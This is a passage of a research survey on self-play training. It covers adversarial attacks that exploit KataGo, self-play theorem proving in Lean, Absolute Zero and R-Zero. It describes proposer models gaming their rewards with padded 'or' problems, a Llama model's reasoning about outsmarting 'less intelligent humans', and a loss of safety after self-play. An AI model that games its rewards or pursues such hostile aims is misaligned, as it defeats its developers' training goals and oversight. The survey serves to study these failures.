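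The arms race helped KataGo more than the adversary's final 42% win rate suggests. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Training the adversary that won 42% took 26% as much computing as training its victim. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

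Most of the new attacks were still cyclic and differed in ways a human defender would hardly notice. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu explains that rings can vary in size, in their eyes and liberties, and in whether the group inside is alive. Self-play covers the many variations of ordinary fights reasonably well, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. An adversary finds only one or two of the resulting weak spots, so patching those leaves many others.

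Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 simulations. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the repetition rule changed. The rule almost never matters in normal games, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and more search corrects it more easily than it corrects mistakes about rings.

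Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause because the vision transformer lost too, but a network trained without self-play can have the same weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million human games. Using 24 games from the original cyclic adversary, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70% against a purely convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The network design therefore seems to matter, although they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. Because large rings are also rare in human games, the result also suggests that the deeper problem is a lack of examples.

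### Where matters stand in 2026

KataGo's volunteers switched self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient but give no results for cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiments give little reason to expect the switch alone to remove the weakness.

People can still do well against KataGo in ordinary play if they get a head start. The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points, and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the second game, Shin used a long opening sequence to reduce the space left to fight over, then protected his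 lead. Pelrine had won with the cyclic attack even after giving KataGo a nine-stone handicap.

Similar gaps appear in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* describes agents for the fighting game Street Fighter that became harder to exploit after training in a league, but people could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares ways of training agents for a card game. The agents that kept training against a varied set of fixed opponents did best against four outside opponents, including two language models, but finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other. Ratings within a self-play pool can therefore be a poor guide to results against other opponents.

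### How much the gap matters

Wang and colleagues argue that KataGo shows how serious failures can go unnoticed in a system whose average performance is superhuman. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness. They worry about similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in such open-ended settings than in Go, where the rules are fixed and the attacker can only place stones or pass.

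The other reading is that such gaps matter little without a determined opponent. The researchers could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and they used a seventh as much compute to find the flaw as had been used to train KataGo. A player who doesn't know the cyclic attack will almost never reach a position where it matters, so KataGo will play that person at its rated strength. Defending against any one known attack also takes fairly little compute.

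But only the first attacker has to run the search. Pelrine learned the method from the adversary's game records alone, and it then worked on programs the researchers had never trained against, including FineArt, whose code is not public. How far the second reading holds therefore depends on whether anyone has a reason to look for a weakness, and on how quickly the developers can respond once someone publishes it. Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022, but a newly trained adversary still won most of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network.

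## Theorem proving in Lean, where every proof can be checked

Formal mathematics comes closest to having fixed rules for deciding whether a language model's answer is right, which most questions lack. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and it includes a program that checks each proof step by step. Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. The first step might use the definition of "even" to write m as a + a and n as b + b. The remaining goal is to find a number r for which m + n = r + r. The second step sets r = a + b. The third uses algebra to show that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), which leaves no goals, so Lean accepts the proof. If the second step had set r = a + 1, the algebra would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof.

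### A game without an opponent

The goals left to prove are like a board position, and a proof step is like a move. Lean computes the remaining goals after each step, and the solver wins when there are none. Lean therefore provides an exact simulator and an exact outcome signal, two of the six conditions for self-play. It rejects any proof with a false step, however long and plausible the argument is. No opponent can exploit a correct proof, so a weakness like KataGo's cannot turn a win into a loss.

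Checking a proof takes only computing time, though more than applying the rules of chess. Dong and Ma (2025) report in *STP* that in early experiments Lean took about twice as long to check proofs as their model took to write them, until they began to favour proofs that Lean could check quickly. Formal checking also works for some computer programs. *Propose, Solve, Verify* uses it in place of unit tests, which only try a program on sample inputs.

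Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written in Lean. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a careless translation can make a true statement false or a hard problem trivial.

Lean checks proofs but does not provide an opponent for self-play. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), researchers at OpenAI point out that a theorem prover plays against a set of statements, which does not get harder as the prover improves, as a copy of itself would. The prover also has infinitely many possible moves, since a step can introduce any mathematical expression, such as a + b above. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, add that chess has a fixed starting position, whereas the rules of mathematics do not determine which statement to work on.

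In an early proposal, *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019), two versions of a prover compete to prove the most theorems from a fixed set. In the paper's own example, the set contains 100 known theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once both versions can prove the 100 theorems, small changes to either will not enable it to prove the conjecture, so every match is a draw and learning stops.

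Expert iteration on a fixed set of statements can stall in the same way. In an experiment with Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, Dong and Ma's model had proved about 11% of the statements in its training set. Of its next 2.5 million attempts at the others, 131 succeeded. The OpenAI researchers addressed this problem by collecting statements of widely varying difficulty, which takes much less work than writing full proofs in formal language.

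### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind took that approach much further with AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's training loop to proofs. A pretrained language model suggests steps, a search in Lean looks for a sequence of steps that closes every goal, and the model learns from the proofs the search finds.

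According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the company trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems written by people from ordinary language into Lean. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives a figure of 80 million formal statements, which suggests that each problem was translated in many different ways. AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a translation that produced a false statement could provide practice.

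For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on millions of variants of the problem it was trying to solve. In a Lean discussion forum post summarizing an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli, Rute (2024) explains that the system might first try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. Proofs of these easier cases trained the model further, until it could prove the original statement.

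In July 2024, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They scored 28 points out of 42, which is in the silver-medal range and one point short of gold. AlphaProof solved three of the problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but neither of the two in combinatorics. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

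AI has since gone far beyond competition problems. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The certification doesn't show how Anthropic trained Claude, so the result is not evidence for or against self-play.

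### Minimo and STP

AlphaProof depended on a large store of human mathematics for its problems. Minimo, built by Poesia and colleagues, starts with a language model with random weights and gives it only the axioms of one field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory). It uses Peano, a simpler formal language than Lean. A random model would write gibberish, so the program restricts it to symbols that keep each conjecture well formed. In each round, the model writes 200 conjectures, and a Monte Carlo tree search guided by the same model tries to prove them.

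The search fails on 80–90% of the first conjectures, but it can still produce useful proofs. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 may prove along the way that 2 + 1 = 3, and the program then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as the original conjecture. With this relabelling, the model improved over five rounds, including on theorems it had not trained on, which came from a logic textbook and a Lean teaching game. The provable conjectures all became easy when the program did not relabel.

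The conjectures became harder, but mostly by becoming longer and more complicated. In group theory, the one with the longest proof in the last round was:

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²)))

Here e is the identity, so multiplying any element by e leaves it unchanged. Both sides of the conclusion equal e, though the proof took nine steps. Poesia and colleagues say the problem arises because Minimo cannot reuse its theorems. Mathematicians build on earlier results, which keeps advanced statements and proofs short, while Minimo has to prove everything directly from the axioms.

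Dong and Ma's system, STP, starts with a pretrained language model and works in Lean and Isabelle. The proposer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma used in that proof, and writes a related conjecture. The solver then tries several times to prove the conjecture. The conjecture can become a training example for the proposer if the solver succeeds at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, and the proof uses the lemma.

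STP also filters out artificially hard conjectures. It divides the length of each conjecture's shortest proof by the length of its statement and discards the 20% with the lowest ratios. A long statement with a short proof is likely to be complicated without being deep. To preserve variety, STP gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the unproved statements in its training set.

After 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 statements. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. In a more controlled comparison in Isabelle, Dong and Ma took saved copies of the model from the STP run and continued training them by expert iteration alone. The copies improved more slowly than STP from every starting point. STP's solver proved at least 47% of the invented conjectures, so it had far more correct proofs to learn from. According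 to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), though, STP's conjectures tended to cluster on particular topics.

### Three roles in Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, set out to keep the proposer useful over a much longer run. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, starts with a fixed set of target problems and tries to solve as many as possible. It gives a language model three roles:

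- The proposer reads an unsolved target and writes a simpler problem that might help to solve it.
- The solver tries to prove both the targets and the new problems.
- The guide scores how relevant each new problem is to its target and how cleanly the proposer has stated it.

In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new problem, and Lean checks them. Training then makes the correct proofs more probable, but only for problems that the solver proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer learns from the reward

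R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the solver's solve rate on a new problem, R_solve is 1 − s, so harder problems earn more. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds, and also if the problem is among the 30% with the highest solve rates in that round. The guide's score is

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

Relevance is rated from 0 to 5. Complexity is rated from 0 to 4 and concerns only the conclusion, the part to be proved. Redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions the proof does not need, and 0 otherwise. If complexity is 3 or 4, the whole score is 0. The highest score is therefore 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

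Multiplying the rewards means that a problem has to do well on both. Suppose the target is Schur's inequality, which holds for all a, b, c ≥ 0:

a(a − b)(a − c) + b(b − a)(b − c) + c(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0

The proposer might write any of these three problems:

- Problem A is the same inequality with the added assumption that a ≥ b ≥ c.
- Problem B is (a − b)² ≥ 0.
- Problem C is "a + b ≥ c, or c² > a² + b², or a³ = 7, or abc = 12".

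Problem A is a good stepping stone because the inequality stays the same when a, b and c are swapped, so proving it for one ordering nearly proves it for all. Problem C is true, because if c is greater than a + b, then c² is greater than a² + b², but its last two clauses are padding. The rewards might be as follows, using invented solve rates and scores.

| Problem | Solved | R_solve | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | R_guide | Reward |
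|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only A earns a reward. Without the guide, C would earn the most, and training would push the proposer to write more problems like C.

### The experiment

Bailey and colleagues drew their targets from a public set of problems that other researchers had translated into Lean by machine. They removed easy problems and tried to remove false ones, for example by checking whether an existing prover could disprove them. This left 3,323 problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively on Lean. Only the solver and the proposer learned during self-play.

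For comparison, Bailey and colleagues tested three kinds of reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The best used the same solver updates as Self-Guided Self-Play but no invented problems. After 4 million model outputs, it had solved about 59% of the targets, leaving 1,346 unsolved. Self-Guided Self-Play solved almost 10% of those, although it took 8 million outputs.

To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far:

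R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of generations and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as C grows, C_mid is the value of C at which half the gap between R₀ and A has closed, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling for self-play was 7% higher than for the best reinforcement-learning baseline. Self-play passed the baseline's projected ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds, so the evidence for its advantage does not depend only on its own projected ceiling.

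The projections are fairly stable. When Bailey and colleagues repeatedly fitted the self-play curve to a random half of the data, the projected ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. These tests cannot show that progress would keep following the curve in a much longer run. For example, the solver could level off sooner if the proposer found a new way to earn rewards without helping it.

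After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a related model nearly 100 times as large, did with four attempts per target. The smaller model trained on the targets throughout and used about 1,900 generations per target, including those spent on invented problems. The result therefore shows how much a small model can achieve through long practice on particular problems, but it doesn't show that the model became the better prover in general.

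### What happened without the guide

When Bailey and colleagues removed only the guide, the proposer scored well on its remaining reward, and eventually wrote many more problems that the solver could learn from than it had with the guide. But after about 4 million generations, these problems had begun to degenerate. The share with an "or" in the conclusion rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

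An "or" statement is true if any of its clauses is true, so a proposer can easily write one that has a proof. Adding more clauses makes the proof harder to find without requiring any new mathematics. The proposer and the prover can therefore keep earning rewards while the targets remain unsolved. This failure is similar to the collusion between teacher and student that Pollack and Blair described in backgammon.

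The guide changed the problems more than it changed the number of targets solved. The projected ceiling on the solve rate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. The measured solve rate was higher with the guide throughout the run, which is better evidence that the guide helped.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target made a larger difference. In another test, Bailey and colleagues removed the guide and, instead of showing the proposer targets, asked it for interesting theorems that were not too hard. The proposer learned to write many problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better on the targets than with reinforcement learning alone. Suitable difficulty is therefore not enough when the problems are unrelated to the skills the solver needs.

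They also tried keeping the proposer fixed, as in AlphaProof, where a fixed Gemini model wrote the variants. A fixed proposer beat plain reinforcement learning but did worse than one that learned, even without a guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer wrote, and fewer and fewer of them helped it improve.

The solver can also cause self-play to stall. One of the other reinforcement-learning methods made the solver's answers to each problem nearly identical, so all eight attempts tended to succeed or fail together. Solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, and self-play then reached essentially the same ceiling as that method without self-play. Self-play therefore requires some randomness in the solver, even with an exact checker.

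Bailey and colleagues also looked at whether the invented problems served as stepping stones. Over the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the share of rounds in which a target's invented problem was suitable for training increased as the solver got closer to proving the target. Useful stepping stones would produce this pattern, but so would a solver that was improving for other reasons, because it would also start to prove more of the related problems shortly before it proved the target.

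When Bailey and colleagues ran STP and Self-Guided Self-Play on the same targets, STP was ahead at first, but Self-Guided Self-Play overtook it after about a million generations. An advantage that appears only in longer runs fits the idea that the proposer's drift eventually limits self-play.

### How much the guide understands

Bailey and colleagues take their results as evidence that language models can judge whether a smaller problem is useful for solving a larger one, but people supplied part of that judgement. While developing the guide, the researchers ran a long test, examined the problems the proposer wrote, and revised the guide's instructions to penalize the flaws they found. Under the final instructions, the guide gives a score of 0 to conclusions with many unrelated "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a model can apply such a rule reliably, but not that it would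 have noticed the problem unaided. Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets will require a guide that also learns, because the most useful stepping stones will change as the solver improves.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose a remedy that does not depend on recognizing particular flaws. Their proposer and solver cooperate, unlike the opponents in zero-sum games that most self-play theory covers. They describe a network of all theorems in which two theorems are linked if any solver of a given type would prove them at nearly the same rate. The proposer moves from theorems that the solver has learned to their neighbours in the network. The number of theorems that the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if training works as Chen and Li assume and at least a fixed fraction of the links from any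 finite set of theorems lead out of the set.

That growth might consist only of increasingly complicated arithmetic, so Chen and Li also count the theorems within a few links of those the solver can prove. Six theorems spread over two parts of the network can have many more neighbours than six in a single cluster. Their improved proposer favours problems that add more neighbours. It needs an efficient way to list a theorem's neighbours, which Chen and Li assume is available.

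## Absolute Zero, where running the code gives the verdict

A proposer working in Lean can write a statement that nobody knows how to prove. Computer programs avoid this difficulty because running a program on an input produces the correct output, even if whoever wrote the program didn't know it in advance. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this fact to build a self-play system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR). A single language model writes small Python programs and then answers questions about them. The Python interpreter, which runs the code, serves as both simulator and checker.

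### Three kinds of problem

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three hidden. For example, one program replaces the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a list with 2, 3, 1, 0 and 4, then adds up the results. Given the list [1, 2, 3], it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that fits. The interpreter runs the program on the solver's answer, so [4] is as good an answer here as [1, 2, 3].
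- In induction, it sees five inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that could have produced them. The interpreter also tests this program on five inputs that the solver has not seen.

The verdict on an induction answer is weaker than a verdict from Lean, since a wrong program can still be right on ten inputs.

Training starts from one program, which returns its input unchanged. The model first writes a set of programs and inputs. In each later round, the proposer reads six earlier problems and writes a new one that should differ from them. The interpreter rejects the program if it crashes or uses a forbidden module, such as the one for random numbers. It then runs the program again to check that the output stays the same. A program that returns either of two outputs with equal probability still passes this check half of the time. The solver attempts the remaining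 problems, and reinforcement learning updates the single model that plays both roles.

### The two rewards

To score a new problem, the solver attempts it eight times. If s is the solve rate, the rewards are

r_propose = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

r_solve = 1 if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

The proposer earns 0 for a problem that the solver either never or always solves. A solve rate of 0.25, or two successes in eight, earns 0.75. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a problem that the solver gets right only once in eight attempts. For both roles, a wrong answer in the required format scores −0.5 instead of 0, and a badly formatted one scores −1.

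The formula measures how difficult a problem is, but not whether it teaches anything. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the proposer described a demanding task about rebuilding a matrix from a jumbled list, but the program it wrote used only the list's length, so any 20 items would give the required output. In another experiment, they asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, and the new programs often returned the earlier program's result unchanged.

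### Gains by model size

Zhao and colleagues tested AZR on three sets of programming problems and six of mathematics problems, none of which it had trained on. The overall score is the mean of the programming and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | 5.7 |
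| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 3.2 |

The larger Qwen models gained more, mostly in mathematics, although they were trained only on programs. The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 50.4 was also higher than the 48.6 of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. But that model started from the general version of Qwen2.5, and AZR scored only 46.8 from the same starting point.

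Gains in mathematics on Qwen2.5 models call for some caution. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gain from random rewards mainly to test problems in the model's pretraining data. On newly made arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. The cause is still disputed, but the finding matters for AZR because MATH-500 is one of its six mathematics tests. AZR's result on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, is better evidence, because the gains from random rewards largely vanished on that test. The 14-billion-parameter coder model went from solving none of the 30 problems to solving six (20%).

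Training the model to propose tasks improved scores less than training it to solve them. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, starting from the general 7-billion-parameter model, the overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained both roles. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the 7-billion-parameter coder model. Training only the solver raised its programming average from 46.6 to 55.0. Adding AZR's proposer reward raised it to 56.9 but did not improve mathematics results. The solver-only figures come from a single run, so the exact difference is uncertain.

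*CompassPlay* replaces the difficulty reward with a reward for problems that would change the solver's weights in the same direction as 32 human-written mathematics problems. This added another 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics. As in Lean, problems of equal difficulty can differ in how much they help the solver improve.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The abstract of the conference version of *Absolute Zero* describes "zero data" more precisely as using no "external human or distillation data". Distillation means training on a stronger model's output. The description applies only to the self-play stage, since Qwen2.5 and Llama had already been trained on human text and code.

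People also wrote the proposer's instructions, which include a fair amount of advice about what a good problem looks like. The instructions ask for a program that needs "deep algorithmic reasoning", describe the task as an IQ test, and suggest ingredients such as trees, recursion and dynamic programming.

Starting with human-written problems did not obviously help. When Zhao and colleagues began with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, AZR did better at first but levelled off at about the same programming score as without them, and its mathematics score was lower.

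### An alarming trace

While training the Llama model, Zhao and colleagues found a passage of reasoning they call the "uh-oh moment". At step 132, in the proposer role, the model generated a plan to design a "ludicrous and convoluted" function, with the stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

The passage is weak evidence of a hostile goal. The model had been told to write a puzzle that would test someone's intelligence, and it earned more reward for puzzles that the solver usually failed, so a plan to outsmart the reader is close to a dramatic restatement of the task. Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages from this model and conclude that such systems still need oversight.

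In broader tests, reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave harmful requests to AZR models based on Qwen2.5. Every model responded safely less often than it had before self-play. The researchers also did a new training run of 200 steps, testing the model every ten steps, and its rate of safe responses tended to keep falling. These tests compare trained models only with their earlier versions, so they do not show whether training on self-invented problems does more damage than other training on code would.

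### What the training changes, and where it stalls

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested the effect of AZR on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter coder models using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. The trained models did better when k was small. The original models did slightly better when k was large, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the training did not clearly narrow the range of problems the models could solve. These results suggest that self-play mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on a problem from one in a hundred to one in five, which helps greatly if it has one attempt but hardly at all if it has a thousand.

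Chae and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for a limit on AZR, which learns only from answers that the model itself produces. If each update multiplies an answer's probability by some factor, an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Real language models give almost every text a tiny probability, so in practice the limit is that training will hardly ever come across very unlikely answers. The argument also treats each answer separately, but updating a neural network for one answer changes its probabilities for others too. The argument is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that AZR cannot go beyond its starting model. AlphaZero can find unlikely moves by search, whereas AZR improves only by trying several answers and reinforcing the ones that pass.

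The answers also became less varied during training, which leaves fewer distinct answers to reinforce. Variety fell more slowly in the 3-billion model when Chae and colleagues kept the proposer fixed. Meanwhile, the proposer's problems grew harder, as intended. Changing its reward to 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, lowered the final accuracy by 2%.

### Separating the filter from the score

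In AZR, the interpreter keeps faulty problems out of training and marks the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two functions to find out which prevents collapse. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and only the task of predicting a program's output.

The filter admits a program if it runs and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, the system accepts any response it can read as a program and an input. The solver is rewarded either for matching the true output or for agreeing with itself. The self-agreement reward for an answer is the share of the solver's 16 answers to the problem that match it, counting the answer itself. If 12 of the 16 agree, each of those 12 earns 0.75, right or wrong. The proposer's reward is based on one minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or an output the proposer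 supplied.

| Proposer's reference | Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Own claim | Self-agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Own claim | True output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Self-agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
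| Own claim | Self-agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 0.14 in Python and about 0.53 in the second language, which Pu and colleagues designed for the experiment. In Python, every run with the filter reached at least 0.67, and every run without it fell below 0.01, regardless of the rewards. Scores for inferring inputs and for writing programs also rose with the filter and collapsed without it.

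### Why agreement favours ambiguous problems

It might seem that bad problems would earn low rewards and so have little influence. Pu and colleagues found the opposite for the self-agreement reward. Suppose the solver gets the output of a clear program right in 10 of 16 attempts and makes six different mistakes in the rest. The average reward is

(10 × 10/16 + 6 × 1/16) / 16 ≈ 0.41

Now suppose that a program prints a set of words in an order that changes from run to run. There is no right answer, but the solver may still make the same guess 15 times out of 16, which gives an average reward of about 0.88. The solver's answers can therefore agree more on this ambiguous program, where it repeats a habitual guess, than on the clear one, where it works carefully.

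Once all 16 answers agree, each earns a reward of 1, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from and can't correct the solver if the answer is wrong. In the unfiltered Python runs with this reward, the gap between average agreement and true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps, so the solver's answers almost always agreed and were almost always wrong.

The unfiltered runs also failed when rewarding the true output. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on the order of a set, the display of decimals or some side effect. Matching the recorded output of such a program is weak evidence that the solver understood the code.

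### A proposer that knew the truth made things worse

With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreeing with itself, the run collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the true output than when it used the proposer's own answer. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". They suggest that a reward based on the true output pushes the proposer toward clean, well-structured programs, which are the ones the solver learns to agree on fastest. Because the solver's own reward doesn't depend on the true output, better problems only make it reach a false consensus sooner.

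The finding is less certain than the filter's effect. It is not obvious why clean problems should lead to agreement faster if ambiguous ones are the easiest to agree on, and Pu and colleagues did not test the explanation separately. In the second language, the proposer with access to the truth also ended with the better solver, at 0.38 compared with 0.18.

### The fully deterministic language

Several causes remain possible with Python, because the model was trained on so much of it and its outputs can be ambiguous. The second language has 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(x, SUB(y, x)) with x = 1 and y = 6 gives 5. Every valid expression gives exactly one whole number, and the language was not in the model's pretraining data.

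Solvers rewarded for self-agreement without the filter still fell well below their starting accuracy, so ambiguous outputs and interpreter faults cannot fully explain the drop. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy, so their failure in Python seems to come from problems without a definite answer, which the second language cannot produce.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter is redundant there for solvers rewarded using the true output. It may still have helped those solvers learn, since when both roles used the true output, accuracy was 0.61 with the filter and 0.50 without it. But with 150 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 0.04, so small differences are hard to interpret.

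### How strict the filter must be

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected Python programs through, using the two rewards that don't use the true output. When 5% got through, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several kinds of task was still slightly above its starting level at 40%, so it would not have shown the collapse.

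Another run used a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy was 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 under the strict filter. The late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, which is odd and may mean that results vary a good deal between runs.

Even with a strict filter, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool, mainly because the rest no longer matched the solver's level. Letting in faulty programs did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

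### The filter is itself a source of truth

Pu and colleagues describe the self-agreement reward as having no access to the truth. This is true of the reward but not of the whole system, because the filter runs every program in the interpreter. Even in the filtered run where neither reward used the true output, the interpreter still determined which problems had a definite answer. The solver's most common answer to such problems has a good chance of being right, so rewarding agreement can also reward accuracy. The stable runs therefore show that self-play can work with less outside truth than AZR uses, but they do not show that it can work without any.

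For code, this minimum takes only two short runs per program. Systems such as R-Zero have no equivalent test, so they also use the model's own answers to choose which questions to keep. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) extends execution checks to questions about video. Its questions are about events in worlds that a program generates, so the correct answers come from the record of the program's run, without a judge model or a majority vote.

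## R-Zero and Language Self-Play, where the model judges itself

A mathematics problem written in English usually has one right answer, but a code interpreter can't run it to find that answer. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) that there is no reason to trust an answer supplied by the proposer over the solver's when both started as the same model. They therefore had the solver attempt each arithmetic or algebra problem several times and treated its most common answer as correct.

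Starting from a single prompt that named the topic, a 3-billion-parameter model rewarded by a vote among its own answers improved from 79% to 95% accuracy on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. When the reward depended only on the format of the answer, the same model reached 83% and 55%. The vote therefore accounts for most of the gain in multiplication but less than a third of the gain in equations.

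### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematics in general. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. R-Zero keeps its proposer and solver as separate models. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps against a frozen solver, and then the solver trains for 15 steps on questions from the frozen proposer.

To score a new question, the solver answers it ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

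r = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − C/B)

B is the number of questions in the batch, and C is the number in this question's cluster of similarly worded questions. Without that penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do, and 0 if all ten do.

After its training steps, the proposer writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and uses the most common answer as the label. The solver then earns a reward of 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise. No source outside the two models provides the correct answer, so p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their accuracy.

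### A question the majority gets wrong

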